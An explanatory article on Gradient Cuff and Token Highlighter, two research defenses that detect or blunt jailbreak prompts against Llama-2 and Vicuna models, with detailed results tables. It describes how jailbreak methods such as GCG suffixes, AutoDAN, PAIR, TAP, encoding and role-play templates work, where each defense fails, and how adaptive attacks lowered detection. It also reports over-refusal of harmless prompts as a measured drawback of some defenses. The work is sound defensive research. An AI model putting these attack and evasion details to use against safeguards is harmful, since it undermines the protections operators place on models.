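# Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter: two defenses that use a language model's own refusals and gradients against jailbreaks

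## Jailbreaks and the defenses available in early 2024

Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter are methods for defending large language models against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as one for help with fraud. Xiaomeng Hu and Tsung-Yi Ho of the Chinese University of Hong Kong developed both methods with Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research. Both methods use the model they guard, called the protected model, and neither involves training a new one. Gradient Cuff measures how readily the protected model refuses a prompt and slight variations of it. Token Highlighter finds the parts of a prompt that most affect whether the model begins its answer by agreeing, and weakens them before the model answers.

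Hu, Chen and Ho posted *Gradient Cuff* (2024) on 1 March 2024, revised it that November and presented it in December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They posted *Token Highlighter* (2024) that same month, and its conference version (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) appeared on 11 April 2025 in the AI alignment track of the AAAI proceedings. The attacks and rival defenses in both papers date from 2023 and the first months of 2024.

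### Refusals, sampling and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A model that has only learned to continue text will continue a harmful request much like any other, so developers train it further, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. If they prefer answers that decline dangerous requests, openings such as "I'm sorry" become more probable after such requests.

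Safety training of this kind changes how probable each token is, without adding a separate rule that blocks a topic. Chat systems usually draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. In both papers Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and a "top-p" of 0.9, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. These settings reduce the randomness but don't remove it. *SafeDecoding*, a paper on another defense, reports that harmful continuations are more probable than harmless ones under a jailbreak, but that safety disclaimers still rank among the top candidates. The same prompt can therefore be refused once and answered the next time. If a refusal has a probability of 0.3, ten attempts will produce three refusals on average, and a single attempt is weak evidence of which kind of prompt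 it was.

A model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long vector of numbers. Unlike tokens, which are discrete, embeddings are continuous, so one can change them by any amount and see what happens to the output. A gradient lists how fast a chosen quantity, such as the probability that the answer begins with "Sure", rises or falls as each number in the input changes. The gradient's length, or norm, summarizes how sensitive the quantity is overall. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has norm √(3² + 4²) = 5. Calculating a gradient exactly requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and embeddings as well as its text. One can also estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the results.

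### The attacks

Hu and colleagues began both sets of experiments with 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test collection, and ran each through six attack methods. Both papers use GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. The Gradient Cuff experiments add Base64 encoding and translation, while the Token Highlighter experiments add AIM and Manyshot, so the two papers' averages over six attacks cover different sets of attacks.

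GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, appends a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful instruction. It uses the model's gradients to search for tokens that make the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request. This search requires white-box access, but the resulting suffix sometimes works on other models.

AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best-scoring candidates, and it needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to an answer. PAIR needs only the target's replies. One language model writes a prompt, another grades the result, and the first revises the prompt. TAP works similarly but explores several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones.

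Encoding and translation change a request's form but keep its meaning. Base64, for example, is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Translation exploits languages in which models have had little safety training, such as Zulu, an example given by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defenses. Hu and colleagues call their translation attack "low resource language", but they translated into German, French, Swedish and Chinese, so it is a milder test than the name suggests.

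AIM uses a fixed, manually written template to get the model to play an amoral character. Manyshot puts a long series of invented exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before the real request. Hu and colleagues used 32 such exchanges and combined them with GCG suffixes to make the attack stronger.

The two protected models differ greatly in how well they resist these attacks. Llama-2-7B-Chat is Meta's safety-trained chat model. Vicuna-7B-V1.5 is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. In the Token Highlighter experiments, the six attacks succeeded 73% of the time on undefended Vicuna and 11.5% of the time on undefended Llama. TAP and AIM never succeeded on Llama. A defense therefore has much more room to show an effect on Vicuna.

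### How researchers score a defense

Suppose a tester sends 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless prompts to a model with a detector in front of it. The detector blocks 60 of the jailbreaks. The model refuses 15 of the remaining 40 and answers 25. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbreak prompts that get through, is 25%. For Gradient Cuff, Hu and colleagues count refusals by both the detector and the model in the true positive rate (TPR), so the TPR is 75%. Of the harmless prompts, the detector blocks four and the model refuses one, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 5%.

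TPR and FPR have to be read together, because a detector can reach a TPR of 100% by blocking every prompt or an FPR of 0% by blocking none. When attacks are rare, even a modest FPR can mean that most blocked prompts are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the detector in the example would stop 75 of the 100 jailbreaks in 100,000 prompts and refuse 4,995 harmless prompts.

A defense's TPR, as defined, also includes refusals the model would have made without the defense. In the Gradient Cuff experiments, undefended Vicuna has a TPR of 23.3%, which is the baseline for any defense of it.

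ASR depends on how the answers are judged. For their main Gradient Cuff results, Hu and colleagues searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counted every answer without one as a successful attack. The ASR on undefended Vicuna was 76.7% by this method, 46.4% when GPT-4 judged the answers, and 42.5% with Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe text. The phrase search can overcount successes because a model can misread an encoded request and give a useless answer that contains no apology. The Token Highlighter experiments use Llama Guard 2 throughout, so ASR figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

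FPR counts refusals, so it doesn't measure whether a defense makes the model's other answers worse. For Token Highlighter, Hu and colleagues therefore report a win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Without a defense, Vicuna scores 0.772 and Llama 0.763.

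All these figures describe attacks that took no account of the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack against a particular defense, knowing how it works or at least being able to query it. If the attacker reworked the 100 jailbreaks in the example and got answers to 45 of them, the ASR would rise from 25% to 45% with no change to the detector.

### The earlier defenses

Hu and colleagues mainly compare Gradient Cuff with four earlier defenses. In these experiments, none of the four needs any model besides the protected one, whereas a guard model such as Llama Guard is a second model that someone has to train. They tested the four defenses on the same six attacks as Gradient Cuff and on 100 harmless prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

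| Defense | Llama: TPR | Llama: FPR | Vicuna: TPR | Vicuna: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 73.2% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 76.3% | 0.4% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Erase-Check | 86.5% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 82.0% | 13.4% | 47.2% | 3.4% |

**Perplexity filtering** relies on GCG suffixes being unusual text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of n tokens, it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, and the threshold controls the FPR. Neel Jain and colleagues tested the filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) and noted that a user whose prompt is rejected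 may get no response.

The perplexity filter stops GCG but does almost nothing against other attacks. In the Token Highlighter experiments, it cut the ASR of GCG on Vicuna from 87% to zero but left the ASR of the other five attacks unchanged. Fluent prompts have ordinary perplexity, so the filter doesn't catch them. It can also miss prompts that look like gibberish to a person. On Llama, the filter and the model together refused only 4% of the Base64 prompts.

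**SmoothLLM** exploits a different weakness of optimized suffixes, their sensitivity to small changes. Alexander Robey and colleagues found in *SmoothLLM* (2023) that inserting 10% more random characters into a GCG suffix, or scrambling a stretch of that length, brought its ASR below 1%. Their defense makes many copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, and takes a vote across the model's answers on whether it is refusing. It needs no access to weights, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a wrapper for any language model.

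SmoothLLM's random changes also damage harmless prompts. The table doesn't show this because SmoothLLM almost never refuses a harmless prompt, but the answers get worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, Llama scored 27.1% with SmoothLLM and 41.1% with the perplexity filter. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 0.772 to 0.481. The method is also slow, and with 110 copies per prompt, the average running time on Vicuna rose from 0.41 to 4.24 seconds. Fluent attacks still work, because a readable prompt remains readable with some wrong letters. SmoothLLM's TPR against AutoDAN on Vicuna was zero.

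Jiabao Ji and colleagues tried to fix this in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which replaces the character noise with changes meant to preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. When Hu and colleagues tested the summarizing version on Vicuna, the average ASR fell to 13.2%, compared with 35.2% for SmoothLLM. The win rate dropped further, to 0.301; a summary of a question often leaves out what the user wanted to know.

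**Erase-Check** is the only one of the four with a guarantee. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed it as erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It deletes parts of the prompt, runs a safety checker on the original and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the checker flags any of them. If an attacker adds a suffix no longer than the maximum deletion, one of the shortened versions is the bare harmful request, so the defense is at least as likely to catch the jailbreak as the checker is to catch the bare request.

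The same logic multiplies false alarms, because a harmless prompt has to pass every check. If the checker wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 110 checks would reject 1 − 0.98¹¹⁰, or about 89%, of harmless prompts. Real errors are not independent, but the measured FPRs of 98.8% and 86.2% are similarly high. Kumar and colleagues themselves reported that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the deletions get longer, especially with Llama 2 as the checker, and named running time as the main limitation. Hu and colleagues used the protected model as its own checker, so their figures are evidence against that version of the method. A dedicated classifier might raise fewer false alarms.

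**Self-Reminder**, which Yueqi Xie and colleagues published in 2023, is by far the simplest. It changes the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places around the user's text, so that the model reads a reminder to answer responsibly, once before the request and once after it. The effect varies by model. Llama became overcautious, as its FPR reached 13.4% and its win rate fell by about a third, from 0.763 to 0.501. Vicuna kept most of its win rate, at 0.684, but the reminder often failed to protect it. The TPR against AutoDAN was 3.8%, and AIM succeeded 87% of the time with the reminder and 85% without it.

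## Gradient Cuff: detecting jailbreaks from refusals and their sensitivity

Gradient Cuff samples several answers to a prompt and blocks the prompt if most of them are refusals. Otherwise, it adds a little random noise to the prompt's embeddings and blocks the prompt if the noise changes the refusal rate enough.

### The refusal loss

Hu and colleagues write p(x) for the probability that the model refuses a prompt x. They define the refusal loss as φ(x) = 1 − p(x), the probability that the model doesn't refuse. This probability depends on every answer the model might give, so Gradient Cuff estimates it from a sample. It draws N answers, sets Yᵢ to 1 if answer i is a refusal and to 0 if it isn't, and computes

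f(x) = 1 − (1/N) Σ Yᵢ

If the model refuses three times in ten, f(x) is 0.7. Gradient Cuff identifies refusals by searching for certain English phrases, and Hu and colleagues use the same search to score their main results.

To see how the refusal loss responds to small changes, Hu and colleagues shifted a set of prompts along two random directions in the embedding space, by up to 0.02 either way, and averaged f over the set at each point. The resulting "landscape" is lower and steeper for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. It is lower because the model refuses some jailbreaks some of the time, and steeper because slight shifts change how often it refuses. But all the jailbreaks in this plot came from GCG, and SmoothLLM had already exploited the fragility of GCG suffixes, so the plot is weak evidence about readable jailbreaks.

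### Estimating the gradient

Developers can normally calculate a model's gradients exactly, but they can't do this for the refusal loss. The model draws discrete tokens, and the phrase search turns the finished text into a 0 or a 1. Neither step has a usable derivative. Hu and colleagues therefore use zeroth-order estimation, which needs only the values of a function. The method is basically to move a short distance in a random direction, measure how much the function changes, and divide by the distance. Repeating this in several directions gives a rough estimate of the slope. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviews such methods.

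Gradient Cuff draws P random vectors u₁, …, u_P from a standard normal distribution, each as long as a token embedding. For each one, it adds μuᵢ to the embedding of every token in the prompt, where μ is a small number, and samples N answers to the noised copy. The estimated gradient is

g(x) = (1/P) Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ

Adding the same vector to every token's embedding shifts the prompt's average embedding by that vector. The estimate therefore has 4,096 dimensions for a 7B Llama model, however long the prompt is. The formula in the Gradient Cuff paper omits the factor 1/P, as does the matching formula in the primer, although the primer's text describes an average. The gradient norms in the Gradient Cuff paper fit only the averaged version.

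Liu and colleagues describe the choice of μ as a compromise. A smaller μ brings the estimate closer to the true slope, but if μ is too small, noise in the function values hides the real change. The estimate's mean squared error also grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of directions. With 4,096 dimensions and ten directions, this error is on the order of 410 times the squared norm of the true gradient, so g(x) is a very poor estimate of the gradient. Gradient Cuff can still work because it only needs a score that tends to be higher for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts.

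### The algorithm

For each incoming prompt, Gradient Cuff takes these steps:

1. **Sampling stage.** Sample N answers and compute f(x). If f(x) is below 0.5, return a fixed refusal.
2. **Gradient stage.** Otherwise, sample N answers to each of P noised copies and compute g(x). If its norm exceeds a threshold t, return the same refusal.
3. Otherwise, let the model answer the original prompt as usual.

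In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues set N and P to 10 and μ to 0.02. The sampling stage then blocks a prompt only if the model refuses at least six times in ten. If a jailbreak has a 30% chance of refusal, the sampling stage blocks it about 5% of the time, so the gradient stage has to catch most jailbreaks of this kind. A prompt blocked at the sampling stage needs only ten answers, while one that goes through both stages needs N(P + 1) = 110, plus the one that the user sees.

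The operator chooses a target FPR and uses harmless prompts to set the threshold t. Suppose the target is 5% and the sampling stage rejects 12 of 1,000 harmless prompts. The gradient stage may then reject 38 more, so t is the 39th-largest gradient norm among the remaining prompts. Setting t requires no jailbreaks, so it isn't tuned to any particular attack.

### What the gradient norm measures

Hu and colleagues' settings make it possible to translate the gradient norm into numbers of refusals, though the arithmetic that follows is not in their paper.

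A standard normal vector with 4,096 components has a length of about √4,096 = 64, and two such vectors are almost perpendicular. Suppose the model never refuses the original prompt and refuses noised copy i kᵢ times in ten. Then f drops from 1 to 1 − kᵢ/10, and dividing the change by 0.02 gives −5kᵢ. Averaging over the ten copies gives

‖g(x)‖ ≈ (1/10) × 5 × 64 × √(Σ kᵢ²) = 32 √(Σ kᵢ²)

If the model refuses every copy every time, the norm is 32 × √1,000, or about 1,012. For GCG prompts on Llama, Hu and colleagues report that the median and 75th percentile of the norm are both 1,013.24. At least half of the GCG prompts they measured therefore seem to have reached the maximum, which would mean that Llama answered the original prompt all ten times and refused all 100 times after noise was added. Without the factor 1/P, the maximum would be about 10,120.

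The same formula gives a meaning to the thresholds:

| Model | Threshold | Refusals needed, spread evenly over the copies | Refusals needed, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 131.19 | 13 in 100 | 5 in 10 for one copy |
| Llama | 429.33 | 43 in 100 | 10 in 10 for two copies |

The gradient stage thus amounts to counting how often the model refuses noised copies, with extra weight on copies it refuses repeatedly. Llama's threshold is higher because noise can also cause many refusals of harmless prompts, which the detector has to tolerate to keep its FPR low.

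Chance can also produce a large norm. If the model refuses the original k₀ times, the formula becomes 32 √(Σ (kᵢ − k₀)²). If the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, with or without noise, the true gradient is zero, but the counts still vary from one set of ten answers to the next, and the typical norm is about 32 × √42, or 207. That is above Vicuna's threshold and below Llama's, so on Vicuna the gradient stage can block a prompt just because the model sometimes refuses it, even if the noise has no effect.

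### The error bound

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error. They assume that the gradient of φ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it differs between any two points by at most L times the distance between them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate g(x) lies within ε of the true gradient. The paper gives δ as of order 1/N + 1/P and ε as of order 1/√P, so the guarantee improves with more samples and more directions.

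These expressions describe how the error shrinks, but they leave its size open. The proof gives an explicit bound:

ε = √d · L · μ + r + √d · ε_f / μ

Here d is the number of dimensions, r accounts for the error from using few directions, and ε_f is the error allowed in the sampled refusal loss. With the paper's settings, the last term is 64 × ε_f / 0.02, or 3,200 ε_f. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that f(x) is within ε_f of φ(x) with probability at least 1 − p(1 − p)/(N ε_f²).

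For a prompt that the model refuses 10% of the time, with N = 10, a probability of 90% requires ε_f = 0.3, and the last term alone is 960. That is almost as large as the largest norm the method normally produces, and about seven times Vicuna's threshold. Reducing this term to the threshold at the same probability would take about 535 answers per copy. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance at N = 10. It also doesn't establish that jailbreaks have steep gradients, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't guarantee detection, and the case for Gradient Cuff rests on the experiments.

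### Detection rates

Hu and colleagues ran each of the six attacks with five random seeds and set the threshold for a target FPR of 5%. Besides the four earlier defenses, they tested two that require training, Llama Guard 2 and SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding fine-tunes a copy of the protected model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then uses it to steer the choice of tokens.

| | Llama: Gradient Cuff | Llama: Llama Guard 2 | Llama: SafeDecoding | Vicuna: Gradient Cuff | Vicuna: Llama Guard 2 | Vicuna: SafeDecoding |
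|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 89.2% | 73.0% | 91.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 49.2% | 83.0% | 93.0% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 95.0% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 57.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Base64 | 80.2% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 59.0% |
| **Average TPR** | 88.3% | 76.0% | 95.5% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 88.0% |
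| **FPR** | 2.2% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 28.0% |

On both models, Gradient Cuff had a much higher TPR than the perplexity filter or SmoothLLM, while its FPR stayed below 4%. With only 100 harmless test prompts, the standard error of its FPR is between 1.5 and 1.8 percentage points, so small differences in FPR mean little.

Gradient Cuff did worst against AutoDAN on Vicuna, where about half of the jailbreaks got through. If a fluent jailbreak works nearly every time and keeps working after the noise is added, its refusal loss is high and flat, like that of a harmless prompt. Gradient Cuff can't tell the two apart because it doesn't check the prompt's content. Llama Guard 2, which does, did better against AutoDAN, TAP and translation on Vicuna. Its low average on Llama comes almost entirely from Base64, which it rarely flagged.

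SafeDecoding has the highest average TPR on both models, but it refused 28% of harmless prompts on Vicuna. On Llama, its lead over Gradient Cuff depends on the FPR that an operator accepts. When Hu and colleagues loosened Gradient Cuff's threshold for a comparison with Self-Reminder, its TPR on Llama rose to 96.8% at an FPR of 7.0%, slightly better than SafeDecoding on both counts. Adding Gradient Cuff to Self-Reminder raised the TPR from 82.0% to 92.0% on Llama and from 47.2% to 63.7% on Vicuna, but Gradient Cuff alone did better on both models.

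The two stages contribute differently on the two models, and on Vicuna most of the protection comes from the noised copies used in the gradient stage. With the sampling stage alone, the TPR was 69.8% on Llama but only 29.6% on Vicuna, slightly above the 23.3% that Vicuna achieves with no defense. Adding the gradient stage with a target FPR of 1% raised these figures to 79.7% on Llama and 53.6% on Vicuna. Raising the target to 5% increased them to 88.3% and 74.3%.

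Extra directions also help more than extra answers per copy. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of increasing the number of calls from 10 to 40, at a target FPR of 10%. Raising P from 1 to 7, with N at 5, added 13.7 percentage points to the average TPR, while raising N from 5 to 20, with P at 1, added 2.6 points.

### Other judges, tasks and models

The main results rely on the phrase search, but Gradient Cuff keeps its advantage on Vicuna with other judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gradient Cuff cut Vicuna's ASR from 46.4% to 13.0%, compared with 23.5% for SmoothLLM and 32.0% for the perplexity filter. Llama's ASR with the same judge was 2.8% with Gradient Cuff and 1.9% with SmoothLLM. Hu and colleagues attribute SmoothLLM's good result to its random edits, which can garble a harmful request so badly that the answer is harmless.

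Gradient Cuff leaves the prompts it accepts unchanged, so it should lower a model's usefulness only by refusing. On the MMLU exam, Llama scored 37.8% with Gradient Cuff and 41.1% with the perplexity filter, while Vicuna scored 46.2% and 48.7%. If the rejected questions were about as hard as the others, these gaps imply that Gradient Cuff rejected at least 8% of the questions on Llama and 5% on Vicuna. Both rates are higher than its FPR on chat prompts. A threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt may therefore produce more false alarms on another.

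Hu and colleagues also tested Gradient Cuff on two models from outside the Llama family, Google's Gemma 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. Against Base64, it raised the refusal rate from 1% to 66% on Gemma and from 3% to 100% on Qwen2. Against the only other attack, a set of GCG prompts made for Vicuna, it raised the rate from 89% to 91% on Gemma and from 76% to 97% on Qwen2. They did not test these models against the readable attacks, which were the hardest for Gradient Cuff on Vicuna.

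### Adaptive attacks

Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR, TAP and GCG to Gradient Cuff and tested each attack on both models. In four of the six cases, the TPR changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. TAP on Llama reduced it from 95.0% to 89.8%. The largest drop came from PAIR on Vicuna, which cut the TPR from 69.4% to 35.6% and so raised the ASR from 30.6% to 64.4%. SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter did worse against the same attack, with TPRs of about 19% and 20%.

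The gradient norms help explain why adapting GCG achieved so little. On Vicuna, the median norm fell from 876 to 636, still far above the threshold of 131. In the conference version's checklist, Hu and colleagues list weaker performance under adaptive attack as a limitation, along with the loss of usefulness. They designed these attacks themselves, so the results cover only a few particular adaptations, and a more determined attacker could do better.

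### Cost, refusal phrases and access to the model

On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff raised the average running time from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and peak memory use from 26.1 to 42.4 GB. The time grew by a factor of 11 rather than 110 because the software processed many copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The sampling stage is much faster, taking 0.97 seconds on Llama, compared with 0.42 with no defense. But a harmless prompt normally goes through both stages, so ordinary users face the full delay. Hu and colleagues consider the extra time and memory unavoidable but acceptable, and argue that people may be less willing to use a service without proper safeguards.

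Gradient Cuff also acknowledges that no list of phrases can cover every case, and it responds with the GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2 results. Those results only check the scoring of final answers. The detector still relies on the phrase search, which can mistake an ordinary answer for a refusal. If a user asks for a letter of apology, nearly every good answer will contain "I am sorry", and the sampling stage will block the request. The list can also miss refusals in other languages. An operator could replace it with a better classifier, since the method works with any test that decides whether an answer is a refusal.

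Unlike the sampling stage, the gradient stage needs white-box access, because it adds noise to embeddings. Hu and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model has this access and can deploy the defense. A company that reaches the model only through a text interface could run only the sampling stage, which would add little protection on a model like Vicuna.

Outside researchers can try the method on open models. Hu and colleagues didn't release their code when they submitted the paper, but their group later linked to an IBM repository in reply to tushifire's question on Hugging Face, *Is there a release of the open source implementation of Gradient Cuff?*

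## Token Highlighter: finding and weakening the tokens that lead to agreement

Successful jailbreaks often make a model begin its response with agreement, such as "Sure, here is". GCG searches for suffixes that have this effect, and some of TAP's prompts include an instruction to begin that way. After such an opening, the model is more likely to answer than refuse. Token Highlighter therefore weakens the tokens that most affect the probability of that opening.

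### Affirmation loss and token influence

Hu and colleagues use a fixed agreeable sentence y, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." For a prompt whose tokens have the embeddings x = (x₁, …, xₙ), they define the affirmation loss as

L(x) = −log P(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the model's answer begins with the sentence y. It is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it in y. If y had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, P(y | x) would be 0.36 and the loss about 1.02. A lower loss means agreement is more likely.

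Unlike Gradient Cuff's refusal loss, the affirmation loss requires no sampled answers. The software runs the prompt and the sentence through the model together and reads off the probabilities. Every step has a derivative, so one backward pass gives the exact gradient, which contains a separate vector for each token of the prompt. The length of that vector is the token's influence:

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖₂

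The critical set consists of the nα most influential tokens, where α is a fraction that the operator chooses. Soft removal multiplies the embedding of each of these tokens by a factor β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the embedding becomes all zeros, which Hu and colleagues treat as equivalent to deleting the token. They chose soft removal because earlier work had found that deleting tokens outright makes answers to harmless prompts considerably worse.

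### A worked example

One example is the harmless prompt "How can I keep basil alive on a shady kitchen windowsill through the winter without buying a special lamp?" It has 20 tokens if each word and the question mark count as one. The influence values below are invented.

| Token | Influence | Embedding multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| How | 0.92 | 0.3 |
| ? | 0.81 | 0.3 |
| basil | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| I | 0.47 | 0.3 |
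| keep | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| windowsill | 0.38 | 1 |
| the other 14 tokens | 0.05 to 0.35 | 1 |

With α = 0.25, the critical set has 20 × 0.25 = 5 tokens. With β = 0.3, an embedding for "basil" whose first three values were (0.020, −0.010, 0.030) would now have (0.006, −0.003, 0.009). It points in the same direction but has 30% of its former length. The word "windowsill" ranks just below the top five, so it keeps its full embedding. The model then writes its answer from the five shortened embeddings and the 15 original ones.

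Token Highlighter uses only the order of the influence values, so dividing them all by 1,000 would not change the result. It has no threshold that a harmless prompt could stay below, so it alters every prompt. It also doesn't decide whether a prompt is an attack, so any refusal has to come from the model, whose safety training should have more effect once the jailbreak's wording is weakened. An operator who wants a record of suspected attacks would need a separate detector.

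### What a norm leaves out

A norm discards sign, so the influence score doesn't distinguish tokens that encourage agreement from tokens that discourage it. Soft removal shrinks an embedding from xᵢ to βxᵢ, a change of −(1 − β)xᵢ. If gᵢ is the gradient at that token, log P(y | x) changes by roughly −(1 − β) xᵢ·gᵢ. The dot product xᵢ·gᵢ can be positive, negative or zero, so shrinking a token with a high score can make agreement less likely, more likely or about as likely as before.

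Suppose three tokens all have a gradient gᵢ of (3, 4), and therefore the same influence, 5. If a token's embedding is (1, 0), its dot product with the gradient is 3, and shrinking the embedding makes agreement less likely. If the embedding is (−1, 0), the dot product is −3, and shrinking the embedding makes agreement more likely. If the embedding is (4, −3), the dot product is zero, and shrinking the embedding has almost no effect. A word like "illegally", which might make a model less likely to agree, could therefore end up in the critical set, and weakening it could help the attacker.

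*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) draws the same distinction for language models in general. The norm of a gradient measures sensitivity, or how much a change in the input would change the output. The dot product of gradient and embedding estimates the word's contribution to the output. Computing the dot product would require no extra pass through the model, but Hu and colleagues don't report trying it. Estimates from gradients are also rough for a change as large as 70% of an embedding, so experiments are needed to find out how often Token Highlighter weakens the wrong tokens.

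### Results and the random-token control

Hu and colleagues ran all six attacks on Vicuna and Llama, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. They set α to 0.25 for both models and β to 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama. As a control, they applied soft removal to randomly chosen tokens.

| | Vicuna: no defense | Vicuna: random tokens | Vicuna: Token Highlighter | Llama: no defense | Llama: random tokens | Llama: Token Highlighter |
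|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87% | 49% | 14% | 50% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 72% | 1% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| PAIR | 48% | 50% | 27% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| TAP | 63% | 55% | 38% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Manyshot | 66% | 29% | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| AIM | 85% | 75% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average ASR** | 73.0% | 55.0% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| **Win rate** | 0.772 | 0.743 | 0.698 | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.747 |

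On Vicuna, weakening random tokens as a control lowered the average ASR by 18 percentage points, while weakening the critical set lowered it by 59. This is good evidence that the gradient picks out tokens that matter to the attack. The gap is largest for AutoDAN and AIM, whose readable prompts worked almost as well after random tokens were weakened. PAIR and TAP account for 65 of the 85 jailbreaks that still worked against Token Highlighter. The experiments used a single random seed, and with 100 prompts per attack the standard error of each ASR is up to five points, but most of these differences are far larger.

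The Llama results provide much less evidence about the choice of tokens. Weakening random tokens cut the ASR from 11.5% to 3.0%, and weakening the critical set cut it to 1.8%, a difference of seven jailbreaks out of 600. Most of the improvement is against GCG, whose suffixes are fragile. Token Highlighter made hardly any difference against AutoDAN, the only other attack with an ASR above 8% on undefended Llama.

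Hu and colleagues note that weakening random tokens barely changes the win rate, and suggest that α and β may matter more for usefulness than which tokens the method weakens. Their Vicuna results only partly support this. Weakening random tokens lowered the win rate by 0.029, while weakening the critical set lowered it by 0.074, so more than half of the loss comes from the choice of tokens. This is presumably because tokens that strongly affect how an answer opens also help the model understand an ordinary question.

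*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, may explain the drop in ASR. It reports that as a GCG attack progresses, a model gives less weight to the harmful request within the prompt, and that stronger soft removal restores some of that weight.

### The trade-off between α and β

The results on Vicuna depend heavily on β. Hu and colleagues tried nine combinations of α and β, with the following ASRs and win rates:

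| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 14.2% / 0.698 | 46.3% / 0.751 | 59.7% / 0.772 |
| α = 0.50 | 8.0% / 0.588 | 33.5% / 0.733 | 54.5% / 0.757 |
| α = 0.75 | 9.7% / 0.464 | 21.0% / 0.691 | 50.7% / 0.756 |

At α = 0.25, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 more than triples the overall ASR. AIM's rises from 5% to 85%, the same as with no defense, and AutoDAN's from 1% to 51%. At β = 0.5, the setting for Llama, Vicuna keeps its full win rate but most jailbreaks work again. These two attacks seem to stop working at a fairly sharp threshold in β, and the default for Vicuna is just below it.

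Weakening a few tokens strongly works better than weakening many tokens mildly. With α = 0.75 and β = 0.4, the win rate is 0.691, close to the default's 0.698, but the ASR is 21.0% instead of 14.2%. A larger α generally lowers both the win rate and the ASR, but at β = 0.3, weakening three quarters of the tokens instead of half reduces the win rate by another 0.124 without lowering the ASR.

Hu and colleagues write that they chose the values of β for a balanced trade-off between win rate and ASR, but they name no separate tuning set, and the grid uses the same six attacks and AlpacaEval benchmark as the main results. If they chose β from these results, the 14.2% is probably somewhat optimistic for new attacks. An operator with a different model would also need a collection of jailbreaks to find a suitable β, whereas setting Gradient Cuff's threshold requires only harmless prompts.

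### Other agreeable sentences

The exact wording of y makes little difference. Hu and colleagues repeated the tests with y set to "Sure, here is the what I've got for you." and to just "Here is". The ASR stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% on Vicuna and between 1.8% and 2.2% on Llama. The win rate varied by about 0.02 on Vicuna and 0.01 on Llama.

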